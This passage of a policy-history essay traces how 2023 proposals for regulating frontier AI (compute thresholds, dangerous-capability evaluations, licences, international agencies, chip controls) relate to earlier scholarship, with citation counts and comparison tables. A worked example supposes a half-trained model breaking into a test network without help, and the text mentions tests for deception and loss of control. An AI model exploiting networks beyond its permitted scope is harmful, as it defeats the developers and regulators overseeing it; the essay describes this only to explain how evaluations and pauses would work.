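Miotti objected to relying on these tests because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or of the situations in which they might appear, and developers have discovered some abilities long after millions of people started using a model. He was criticising companies' voluntary policies, under which development continues until a test finds a danger, and thought companies should instead have to show that their models are safe. His objection also applies to any law that only a bad test result can trigger. Shevlane and colleagues partly avoided it by asking developers to use weaker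 models to forecast dangers before training, and to release new models gradually.

### One training run under the rules

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about two months' work for 48,000 H100 chips at full speed. Combining the two papers gives the following steps.

1. The regulator checks whether the planned system is a foundation model. Since the company will train it on a huge range of text, it is. A weather model trained on the same chips would be exempt.
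2. The planned compute is twice the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the company registers the run and applies for a licence to develop the model. It has to show that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks.
3. The company tests its previous model and some small experimental ones. They can find flaws in software but not exploit them, and the company forecasts whether the larger model will be able to.
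4. It repeats the tests at intervals during training. Halfway through, the unfinished model breaks into a test network without help, and the company pauses. It can study the cause, change the training data, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that continuing a risky run might eventually require approval from a regulator or outside auditor.
5. Before release, outside researchers test the finished model and the company applies for a second licence, to deploy it. A small group of customers gets the model first. If they discover a new danger, the company repeats the risk assessment.

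Before training a model, a company can calculate how much compute it will use but can't know how the model will perform on capability tests, so the compute threshold determines who has to run the tests. The results then determine whether training or release goes ahead, because compute alone is too crude a measure for that decision.

Two companies could together train a model past the compute threshold without either using that much compute. If one trained a model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and published it, another could download it and train it further with 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggested light rules on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

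Anderljung and colleagues' two licences, for development and deployment, have precedents in other industries. The deployment licence resembles the approval drug companies need to sell a medicine. Development licences are rarer, but American law requires special certificates for test flights of experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that it could concentrate power in the companies that held licences.

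### How much of this was new

Altman had suggested parts of the scheme in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (reported that March in Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*), he asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and "beyond a certain checkpoint" they would have to work on computers with no outside connection. He didn't define the checkpoint and conceded that his suggestions were "not nearly specific enough". The threshold in OpenAI's 2023 post is therefore partly a return to his own idea.

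The idea of controlling AI through hardware is older still. In the online essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern considered regulating chip factories to delay computer emulations of human brains. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chipmaking, so governments would have few places to watch. The essay credits Berglas with an informal earlier proposal, made between 2009 and 2012. Cihon and colleagues later named large-scale compute as something a central body might govern, and Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking who used a lot of it. None of them tied a legal duty to the size of a training run.

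Shavit's March 2023 method of checking compliance assumed rules that limited total training compute. The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, as DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* reported. The pause letter, also published that month, set a capability threshold, models more powerful than GPT-4, but included no test for it.

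Capability evaluations can be traced most clearly to earlier work. Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the government should be more involved in measuring and forecasting AI. He and Whittlestone developed this into a detailed plan in 2021, and both co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. That paper added tests for weapons, deception and loss of control, and proposed testing models during training.

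The idea of licensing also predated 2023. In 2012 Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for research on artificial general intelligence, like those universities use for medical studies, and a year later Wilson proposed a treaty that would have let experts require permits for dangerous technologies. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The 2023 proposals applied licensing to training runs of a known size.

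Companies' support for regulation wasn't new either, but it became more direct. OpenAI staff had contributed to the 2020 report on checking developers' claims, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders called publicly for an international agency. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, 8 of whom listed an AI company among their affiliations, as did 13 of the 21 authors on the model evaluation paper. The industry's knowledge probably made the proposals more practical, but it also gave leading companies influence over the rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself listed regulatory capture among the risks.

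| Idea | First appearance | 2023 form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Chesterman's red line on uncontrollable systems | General models that could be severely dangerous | Old worry, new definition |
| Compute threshold | Berglas on limiting hardware, by 2012; compute as an object of governance in Cihon and colleagues | Duties above 10^26 FLOP, or a ban above 10^24 | Named in passing before, worked out in 2023 |
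| Capability evaluation | Altman, 2015, in passing; Whittlestone and Clark, 2021, in detail | Tests for extreme risks during and after training | Worked out earlier for other risks |
| Licensing of training runs | Review boards, 2012; Wilson's permits, 2013 | Licences to develop and deploy frontier models | Old instrument, new trigger |
| Certification of countries | None known for AI | Trager and colleagues' trade scheme | New to AI, copied from aviation, shipping and finance |
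| Conditional access to chips | Stafford and Trager's exchange of knowledge for restraint, 2022 | Chips only for certified or treaty states | New combination of export controls and a nuclear-style bargain |
| Sponsorship by AI companies | OpenAI staff in the 2020 report | Public calls and co-written designs | New in scale and directness |

### What happened to the thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Anderljung and colleagues had published the 10^26 figure three months earlier, but the order's drafters may have chosen such a round number independently. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

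The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a stricter threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change it. The Act closely follows the 2023 design, in which a compute threshold triggers tests, but it does not require licences.

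California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, returned to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which closes part of the gap that two companies could exploit. Like the European law, it doesn't require developers to get permission before training, but large developers must publish their safety plans. By then, dangerous-capability tests had become a standard item in legal writing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives them as its first example of what a law could require from frontier developers.

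The main criticism of compute thresholds is that training compute no longer tracks capability well. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for fixed thresholds to work. The 2023 paper had already warned that better algorithms would produce more capable models from the same compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 10^25 in 2025 and little more than 10^24 in 2027, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model.

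Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' test scores, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold falls automatically. A fixed threshold is still useful for identifying the newest leading models as long as they take the most compute. It is much worse at identifying a model that matches last year's leader with less compute, though that model may be just as dangerous. Fixed thresholds therefore suit the definition of frontier AI based on novelty better than the one based on danger, which most of the 2023 arguments for regulation relied on.

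Some campaigners want a far lower limit on chip ownership. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which could perform roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. It also calls for a ban on research, because the need for enormous compute "won't last forever". A limit that low would affect many university departments, which Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to exempt.

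## How much the 2023 authors used the earlier work

Licences, audits and limits on hardware had all appeared in print before 2023, but the people making proposals that year may not have read about them. The simplest check is to look at what they cited. Four of the main 2023 texts on international bodies have reference lists: the July paper by Ho and colleagues comparing four institutions, the August paper by Trager and colleagues on certifying countries, the paper by Hausenloy and colleagues on the MAGIC facility, and Miotti's policy paper arguing for the same facility.

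A reference counts as earlier work on international AI institutions if it dates from before 2023 and either proposes an international body for AI or draws lessons for one from history. General AI safety research doesn't count, nor do studies of bodies like the IAEA that don't discuss AI.

### Three references out of about 255

| 2023 text | References | Dated before 2023 | On international bodies and treaties outside AI | Earlier work on international AI institutions |
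|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 51 | 22 | 9 | 3 |
| Trager and colleagues | about 140 | about 60 | about 40 | 0 |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 35 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Miotti | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three references are Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 article on an intergovernmental panel, Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, and the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

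The total depends a little on which earlier works count. Counting only proposals would reduce it to two, because Zaidi and Dafoe wrote a history. Counting any earlier work on how states or companies compete and cooperate over AI would raise it to only about ten. This broader rule would add several papers to the count for Trager and colleagues, including one on technology races that Trager wrote with Stafford and Dafoe, one on cooperation between AI developers, and one on how European AI rules might spread abroad. It would also add an undated working paper on international governance, which Trager co-wrote, to the count for Ho and colleagues.

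The July paper cites each of the three works once and makes little use of them. Ho and colleagues mention Miailhe in a footnote, next to a newspaper article from March 2023, as an example of "several recent proposals" for an expert body, although his article was five years old by then. They cite the American commission as one of four sources for the remark that policymakers and pundits had suggested joint projects to develop AI or widen access to it. They cite Zaidi and Dafoe when they briefly mention the Atomic Development Authority as a body that would have held a dangerous technology, but they don't discuss why the plan failed. They don't adopt a specific feature or answer an objection in any of the three cases.

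The 2023 authors did use older work, so general indifference to it doesn't explain the low count. Ho and colleagues cite nine sources on existing bodies and treaties, including a 2004 article on how the IPCC works and a 1999 book on the politics of arms control verification. Trager and colleagues went much further. Their bibliography covers aviation audits, money laundering, WTO disputes and the certification of responsibly harvested wood, and they interviewed a senior British aviation safety official. Both groups went straight to the older institutions and passed over most of the people who had already compared those institutions with what AI might need. This fits better with both periods having copied the same historical models than with the 2023 authors having borrowed from the earlier scholarship.

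The two MAGIC texts rely more on recent material. In the paper by Hausenloy and colleagues, 21 of the 35 references date from 2023, as do 25 of the 29 in Miotti's. The current copy of Miotti's paper is dated September 2025, so its reference list may have changed since the Bletchley summit, but it includes nothing later than 2023.

Miotti's link to Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan is indirect. He cites the MAGIC paper, which cites Ho and colleagues, who cite the study. His work doesn't include the study's main lesson, that the 1946 talks stalled partly over who would give something up first.

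Similarly, Trager and colleagues and Miotti both cite the first part of Sam Altman's 2015 essay, on the danger of machine intelligence, but not the second part, where Altman asked for a new agency and for restrictions on companies past a certain checkpoint.

### Old designs that nobody cited

The 2023 papers describe a discussion that had just begun. Ho and colleagues wrote that policymakers, technologists and experts had "recently begun to call for specific global AI governance initiatives", and all seven of their examples come from 2023. They presented their paper as a contribution to "these early conversations". Trager and colleagues wrote that even people calling for international governance "appear to have only nascent ideas" about which kinds would be feasible. The calls they had in mind came from the White House, the Senate, the UN, the BRICS countries and several technology companies,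 all in the spring and summer of 2023.

That was a fair description of the politicians and executives, but not of the scholars. Maas and Villalobos's review, published the same year, found about two dozen proposals for international AI institutions from the previous decade. The table below lists fifteen of the better-known designs and shows whether any of the four papers cites each one.

| Kind of institution | Designs from 2013 to 2022 | Cited in any of the four papers |
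|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Miailhe; Kemp and others | Miailhe |
| Forum or standard-setter | Erdélyi and Goldsmith; Kemp and others | None |
| Enforcement agency | Wilson; Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy; Turchin and others; Nindler; Chesterman | None |
| Emergency response | Pauwels | None |
| Joint laboratory | Dewey; Slusallek; Fischer and Wenger; Stix; Kemp and others | None |
| Benefit sharing | O'Keefe and others; Stafford and Trager | None |

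The gap between the earlier work and its use in 2023 is widest for enforcement agencies, which attracted the most attention that year. When Trager and colleagues mention an "IAEA for AI", they cite OpenAI's May 2023 post, although Nindler and Chesterman had each designed such an agency. Hausenloy and colleagues note that others had proposed a panel like the IPCC for AI, but cite no source.

The earlier scholars read one another's work, at least to some extent. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues cited a 2019 report by Eleonore Pauwels for UN University, a paper proposing an "agile" model for governing AI and robotics, and a 2014 article calling for three treaties on autonomous weapons. So a small, cross-referenced literature existed by 2020, but the 2023 papers mostly did not build on it.

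### People who wrote in both periods

Some of these writers knew far more of the earlier work than they cited. Five of the eleven people who wrote the July paper had already published on AI governance: Dafoe, Trager, Brundage, Bengio and Hadfield. They discussed early work for it at a seminar in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. That same year, Trager and Stafford had designed a bargain between leading and lagging states. The August paper omits it but cites its companion paper on races.

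The absence of citations to earlier proposals for an international AI body doesn't prove that a paper's team was unaware of them. The best example is José Jaime Villalobos, one of the twelve people who signed the August paper on certification, which cites none. In the same year, he and Maas published the review that catalogued such proposals back to 2013. He may have done most of that reading after August, or have worked mainly on one part of the August paper, such as its appendix on trade law. Either way, you can't tell from the bibliography that at least one person on the team would soon be among those who knew the earlier designs best.

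Ideas also came from people who commented on drafts. Ho and colleagues thank 21 people by name, including Jack Clark, who had co-written the 2021 plan for governments to measure AI systems, and Oliver Guest, who separately called for an inspection agency.

Stewart Patrick's case, also on the list, suggests that such contact can easily fail to pass anything on. Cihon and colleagues cited his 2014 essay on "good enough" global governance in their 2020 paper, which applied the concept of a regime complex to AI. Yet when he and Emma Klein recommended a regime complex for AI in 2024, they thought that few analysts had applied the concept there. He may have read the 2020 paper and counted it among the few. But scholars often don't find out who has cited them, and he seems to have known the earlier writers' work less well than they knew his.

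Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis came from outside this circle. The MAGIC paper lists their affiliations as a school in Singapore, the AI company Conjecture and Princeton University. Hausenloy and Dennis could have come across the older work through UN University, which had published both Miailhe's article and Pauwels's report. They wrote a working paper for UN University in July 2023 on the UN's role in governing AI models, but they didn't say they had seen either publication.

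### The same objections, and some missed ones

In their July paper, Ho and colleagues worried that an international body would be slow, that states might not join, and that politics would distort its work. Cihon and colleagues had raised all three problems in 2020, and the July paper doesn't cite them. The two papers make different arguments about these problems, though their headings look similar.

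| Problem | In the 2020 paper | In the July 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness | States take years to negotiate a central body and bring it into force | An existing body can't revise its standards as fast as AI changes |
| Participation | Strict rules keep powerful states out, and poorer ones can't afford many meetings | States need an incentive to join and fear that others will cheat in secret |
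| Politics | Companies capture a single body, and states take issues to whichever forum suits them | Governments choose the experts and press their interests on the science |

The two papers also use different evidence. The 2020 paper relies on trade, environmental and weapons agreements. Ho and colleagues used the IPCC's procedures to discuss political influence on a scientific panel, a 2008 memorandum by the Financial Action Task Force to discuss participation, and arms control to discuss the fear of cheating. Both papers mention the Paris Agreement, but the 2020 paper uses it as an example of weak obligations accepted to bring in the United States, and the 2023 paper as an example of countries reporting on themselves.

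The shared objections are poor evidence that Ho and colleagues drew on the 2020 paper. Several of them study international organisations professionally, and anyone with that training would ask whether a new body could act quickly, attract members and resist political pressure. They also seem to have lost little by not citing it.

The other two groups had more to learn from it. Hausenloy and colleagues offer the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for MAGIC because it replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with "the safer HFC technology". The 2020 paper had used the spread of HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which are greenhouse gases, as a warning.

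Another of their precedents is TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on patents and copyright, which they credit with letting developing countries obtain and produce life-saving medicines. The 2020 paper used patents and copyright as its main example of forum shopping by rich countries against the wishes of developing ones. Both accounts can be true, since TRIPS has exceptions for public health. But a proposal for a consortium that promises to share its benefits fairly shouldn't present TRIPS as a simple success.

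Trager and colleagues supported their six-month timetable by citing two quick negotiations, which created the civil aviation organisation and the Financial Action Task Force. In a footnote they accept that many talks take much longer, "particularly when groups of countries have divergent interests", but they give no examples. The 2020 paper gave several, including the Kyoto Protocol. The interests of the United States and China diverge widely on AI, so the slower negotiations are probably a better guide to how long AI talks would take.

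These passages are somewhat better evidence than a missing footnote, because few people would choose HFCs as a model of a safe replacement just after reading about the harm they did. Hausenloy and colleagues probably hadn't read the 2020 paper closely, but the passages don't show what else they had read.

### What officials and executives had read

The four papers have reference lists, which make their use of earlier work easier to trace. Like that spring's opinion essays, the calls that reached the most people had none. In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues name António Guterres, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman, Rishi Sunak and Ian Hogarth as the prominent supporters of an international response. We can only guess what most of them had read, because there is little public testimony.

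Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford in a note for comments on their 2021 plan, which is the firmest evidence about anyone close to government. He must have known the plan at least in outline, but it concerned national measurement of AI, so the note is not evidence of whether the people behind the Bletchley summit knew the older designs for international bodies.

The American commission's report is the other early work that clearly reached people with influence, since it was written to advise the president and Congress. Some of the commissioners also stayed in the debate. Eric Horvitz was among the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whom Ho and colleagues list as the report's first author, proposed an international panel on AI with Mustafa Suleyman that year. Schmidt already knew the idea of an international response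 to AI, because he had put his name to one two years earlier. However, his commission had recommended a coalition of democracies, which is very different from a panel open to all states.

The executives had well-informed colleagues they could ask. In July 2023 Brundage worked at OpenAI, Hadfield was a contractor there, and Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind. Two Microsoft employees, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, helped to write the August paper, and Ho and colleagues thank Kent Walker, who published Google's policy agenda for AI that May. OpenAI's leaders could have learned about earlier designs for an IAEA-style agency from colleagues. Their one paragraph on the agency has none of the features that distinguish Nindler's or Chesterman's version, such as a role for the Security Council or the forensic work of tracing a rogue system, so if colleagues did brief them, little of the detail reached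 the published text.

Better evidence may exist in private documents. Government briefing papers from before Bletchley would show which studies officials passed to ministers, and early drafts of the OpenAI post would show who had commented on it. The programme of the September 2022 seminar would be especially useful because it would show which older designs people were discussing two months before ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

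## Earlier ideas that the 2023 proposals left out

Most earlier designs had a counterpart in 2023, but a few ideas almost disappeared from the debate that year. Some scholars had wanted to coordinate existing organisations before founding new ones. Others had wanted parliaments, poorer countries and campaign groups to share in decisions, or the same institutions to deal with military AI.

### Coordinating the bodies that already exist

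Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, thought that many groups often tried to govern a new technology without anyone coordinating them. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), they gave the example of nanotechnology, which had more than a dozen significant voluntary codes and programmes in addition to the work of several American agencies. They proposed a governance coordinating committee for each new technology. They thought AI would be a good place to try one because few rules existed and people hadn't yet taken fixed sides.

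The committee would be an "issue manager" and wouldn't regulate anything itself. Its staff would keep a public record of the rules, standards and codes on the technology, look for gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and campaign groups together to deal with them. The staff would try voluntary measures first and ask for new laws only if those weren't enough. They would have some leverage, because an industry that refused to police itself could expect the committee to recommend something more bureaucratic.

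Three years later, Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, proposed a global committee with national and regional ones alongside it. They accepted that nobody can directly enforce voluntary codes, so they looked for others who could put pressure on companies:

- Regulators could punish broken promises. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a company that ignores its own public commitments as deceiving consumers.
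- Courts could use a recognised standard to judge whether a company had been careless.
- Governments and large companies could refuse to buy products that don't meet a standard, as many do with ISO 9000, a standard for quality management.
- Insurers could demand good risk management before they cover a company. After heavy losses from asbestos, they had begun to do this with companies that handle nanomaterials.
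- Funders and journals could turn away research that breaks a code of conduct.

The purchasing rule resembles the import ban in the August 2023 certification scheme. Both use the loss of access to large markets as the penalty, so neither needs an agency with strong powers of its own. Action against broken promises would fit the voluntary commitments that AI companies have signed since, such as the White House accord of September 2026, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. None of these pressures would reach secret projects or government laboratories, both of which worried many of the people who called for inspectors in 2023.

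Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach (2020), in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a permanent committee within the G20. National leaders and important non-state representatives would meet there to track AI risks, compare existing rules and prepare treaties, but the committee would have no enforcement power. They chose the G20 for its influence and because its middle-sized powers have a strong interest in international cooperation. They expected resistance from the rival great powers, from members who opposed any reform of the G20, and from big businesses that valued their informal access to it. They therefore suggested starting with a voluntary forum, which would require no reform.

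In *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (2019), Kemp, Cihon and colleagues preferred a UN coordinator. The International Maritime Organization, the Council of Europe and the parties to the convention on road traffic were each dealing with AI in their own field. The coordinator would connect this work and start treaty talks on neglected subjects such as AI-enabled surveillance and cyberwarfare. The paper's precedent was the UN Environment Programme, which helped bring about the 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer. Alternatively, states could put new institutions under an umbrella organisation, as they did for trade with the WTO.

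### Why new bodies got the attention

Specialists knew of these ideas. Cihon and colleagues mentioned the committees in 2020 as an alternative to a central organisation. A year later, Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the future* built on the same proposal and made coordination one of four roles an AI institution could play, according to Kaushik's (2021) summary of the paper. But none of the main 2023 designs included a coordinating committee.

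In their review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos listed the G20 committee as a way to adapt an existing organisation, but concentrated on new institutions. They wrote that new institutions might cope better with the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI, and seemed to have unusual political support that year. They added that new institutions weren't necessarily more feasible, so their focus was not a judgement against coordination.

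Wallach was still making the case himself. His programme at the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, argued in *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) that a new global body would take time and that existing organisations should start at once. Those organisations could identify which standards most countries accept, keep registries of AI systems and incidents, and perhaps issue a "technology passport" to make cross-border assessments easier.

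Gary Marcus, who had called for a new international agency that April with Anka Reuel, took part in the June workshops behind this framework. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, discusses using soft law while governments are slow to agree on binding rules. So at least two supporters of a new agency came across the alternative, though not necessarily before they called for the agency.

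The idea of coordination had more success after 2023. In 2024 the UN's advisory body recommended an AI office at the UN, similar to the coordinator proposed in 2019, but not an international agency. UN organisations had worked together on AI since 2021 and produced a joint white paper on governing it in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A document from the G20 Research Group records that the G20 had an AI task force by September 2025 and that its members stressed the participation of developing countries. The task force falls well short of a permanent committee of national leaders.

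The effect of not having a coordinating committee is hard to judge, because nobody can say whether companies and governments would have listened to one. The effect of delay at the UN is easier to estimate. The panel that received the 2019 submission reported in June 2019, and its work fed into the Secretary-General's roadmap of June 2020, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Robert Whitfield complained in IPS's *The Regulation Tortoise and the AI Hare* (2023) that Guterres had called for an advisory body on AI in 2020 but was still proposing one three years later.

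If that body had started in mid-2020 and the UN had moved as fast as it later did, the first scientific report and Global Dialogue would have come around the time of the 2023 pause letter. This timeline is probably optimistic, since governments had just turned the Franco-Canadian panel into something weaker.

### Parliaments, poorer countries and campaign groups

Whitfield, who chairs the One World Trust, a group that campaigns for global rules on AI, had gone further in an earlier plan than in his 2023 article. In the version on the Democracy Without Borders site, a world conference in 2023 would start negotiations on a UN framework convention on AI, with a scientific panel and an inspecting authority under it. A parliamentary assembly would oversee all of this. Treaty bodies normally answer to governments, so the assembly would give elected politicians some control over the inspecting authority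 and its intrusive powers.

No UN parliamentary assembly exists. A campaign for one began in 2007 and had the support of more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries by December 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. Whitfield's plan needed states to accept both this assembly and international inspectors, and it would have been hard to get them to accept either.

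The assembly seems to have disappeared from the proposals without anyone arguing against it. Whitfield left it out of his own article in June 2023, where he asked for the framework convention and a forum that, like the Internet Governance Forum, would be open to companies and campaign groups. He preferred the UN to the G7 because the UN includes China and Russia and could give civil society a voice. Before the UN summit of September 2024, his working group at the World Federalist Movement asked for a world conference in 2025 to prepare treaty negotiations, again without mentioning an assembly. States created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue instead. The One World Trust called the process "far too slow".

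*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) found that the framework convention itself got little notice because hardly anyone was discussing how to design a treaty. The idea came back in CIGI's proposal. Under one of its protocols, a core group of countries could found five bodies, none of them a parliament: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency, a laboratory and a body to settle disputes. Other countries would join later.

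Legislators have mostly worked on AI within their own countries. An international conference of parliamentarians urged parliaments to write AI strategies and review their laws on privacy and cybersecurity, according to BGIPU, the British branch of the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The UN Development Programme's *Empowering parliaments to shape our digital future* comments on a set of recommendations that match those of the UN advisory body. It finds "democratic gaps" in them and warns that power could shift from parliaments to governments in the future.

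Earlier writers said more about poorer countries than the 2023 proposals did. Wallach and Marchant observed in 2018 that industry leaders and researchers from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the discussion, while Africa, the Arab world, and South and Central America had little voice. They proposed a global congress in a fairly neutral country, where everyone else could endorse or change the guidelines that had emerged. Wallach later organised a congress, and the interim UN technology envoy gave opening remarks at one of its sessions (Carnegie Council, *Catalyzing Cooperation*, 2021).

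Jelinek and colleagues wanted a separate secretariat through which civil society and countries outside the G20 could join official policy discussions. Kemp and his co-authors went furthest and proposed votes. They took the idea from the International Labour Organization, where each country's government, employer and worker delegates vote separately.

Michael Veale, Kira Matus and Robert Gorwa have criticised superficial participation. One way to apply their criticism is to ask what a group can do when it disagrees. Under the International Labour Organization's rules, it can vote against a proposal. Through a secretariat like the one Jelinek and colleagues described, it can raise an objection with officials, while at most summits it can only make a speech.

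Those who proposed institutions in 2023 considered participation, but they often weighed it against expertise, as with the proposed Commission on Frontier AI, or against speed, as when Trager and colleagues let like-minded states go first. Ho and colleagues presented underserved societies mainly as beneficiaries of their Frontier AI Collaborative. T20 (2023), the G20's network of think tanks, objected in a brief that June that existing initiatives did not reflect the realities of the Global South. According to participants in a discussion held by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2024), civil society groups took part in events around the Bletchley summit but not in the summit itself.

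Poorer states have since gained a seat, because the Global Dialogue is open to every UN member. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, advised the organisers on making it both inclusive and useful. But neither the Dialogue nor the scientific panel can set binding rules, as the Inter-Parliamentary Union reminded members of parliament in *Global governance of AI*. The Kemp proposal for voting rights has not been revived.

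Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, recommended an assembly of ordinary citizens. Such an assembly is already being set up, though it started with climate change. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, again called for an international agency, so that a few companies or powerful states would not decide AI's direction alone.

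The narrow membership of 2023 probably led to duplicated work. Most states had no part in commissioning the International AI Safety Report, so they had a reason to want their own panel. The report and the UN panel now assess much of the same research. Governments might have created a UN panel anyway, but the case for it would have been weaker if more of them had commissioned the report.

### Military AI

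Earlier designs usually included military AI, while most of the 2023 designs set it aside or barely mentioned it. One exception was Thierer's (2023) *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the American think tank R Street. Thierer discussed autonomous weapons at length but put more trust in continuous communication and cooperation than in a new authority.

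| Design | What it did about military AI |
|---|---|
| Wallach and Marchant, 2018 | Listed military use as a concern; held that only an international process could settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons |
| Kemp and others, 2019 | Covered human oversight of military systems; wanted the scientific panel to take up weapons control later |
| Jelinek and others, 2020 | Included autonomous weapons and offensive cyber tools, although the G20 usually avoids security |
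| Chesterman | Drew a red line against weapons that kill without human control |
| Whitfield | Extended inspections to military AI |
| Trager and others, 2023 | Left it out, because arms control would take longer to negotiate |
| Ho and others, 2023 | Suggested that countries might limit it in return for access to AI |
| Thierer, 2023 | Relied on dialogue and cooperation |

Trager and colleagues excluded military AI for a stated reason and put the limit in their title, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The OpenAI post of May 2023 doesn't mention military AI. I know of no 2023 proposal that weighs the earlier proposals on military AI and rejects them.

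The stated reason for leaving out military AI made sense as a negotiating tactic, but a civilian scheme depends on governments being able to tell civilian AI from military AI. A general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army, and a government could move a large training run into a defence programme and so take it out of the agency's reach. The scheme would need a rule for such cases. The wider designs didn't need one because they covered both kinds of AI.

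The UN has also kept military and civilian AI apart. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a UN University paper for the advisory body, listed scope among the decisions that the body's members had to make. The General Assembly then addressed military AI in a separate resolution, 79/239, which the ITU lists beside the Assembly's resolutions on sustainable development and on helping countries build AI skills. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the convention's exemptions for national security and for most private companies to limit its effect.

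No country has joined a civilian certification scheme, so nobody has exploited the loophole yet. But the line between civilian and military AI has already become harder to draw. If the White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, it was treating private companies' products as a security matter, even towards an ally. A civilian agreement would then lose its main advantage, which was that leaving out weapons kept security disputes out of the talks.
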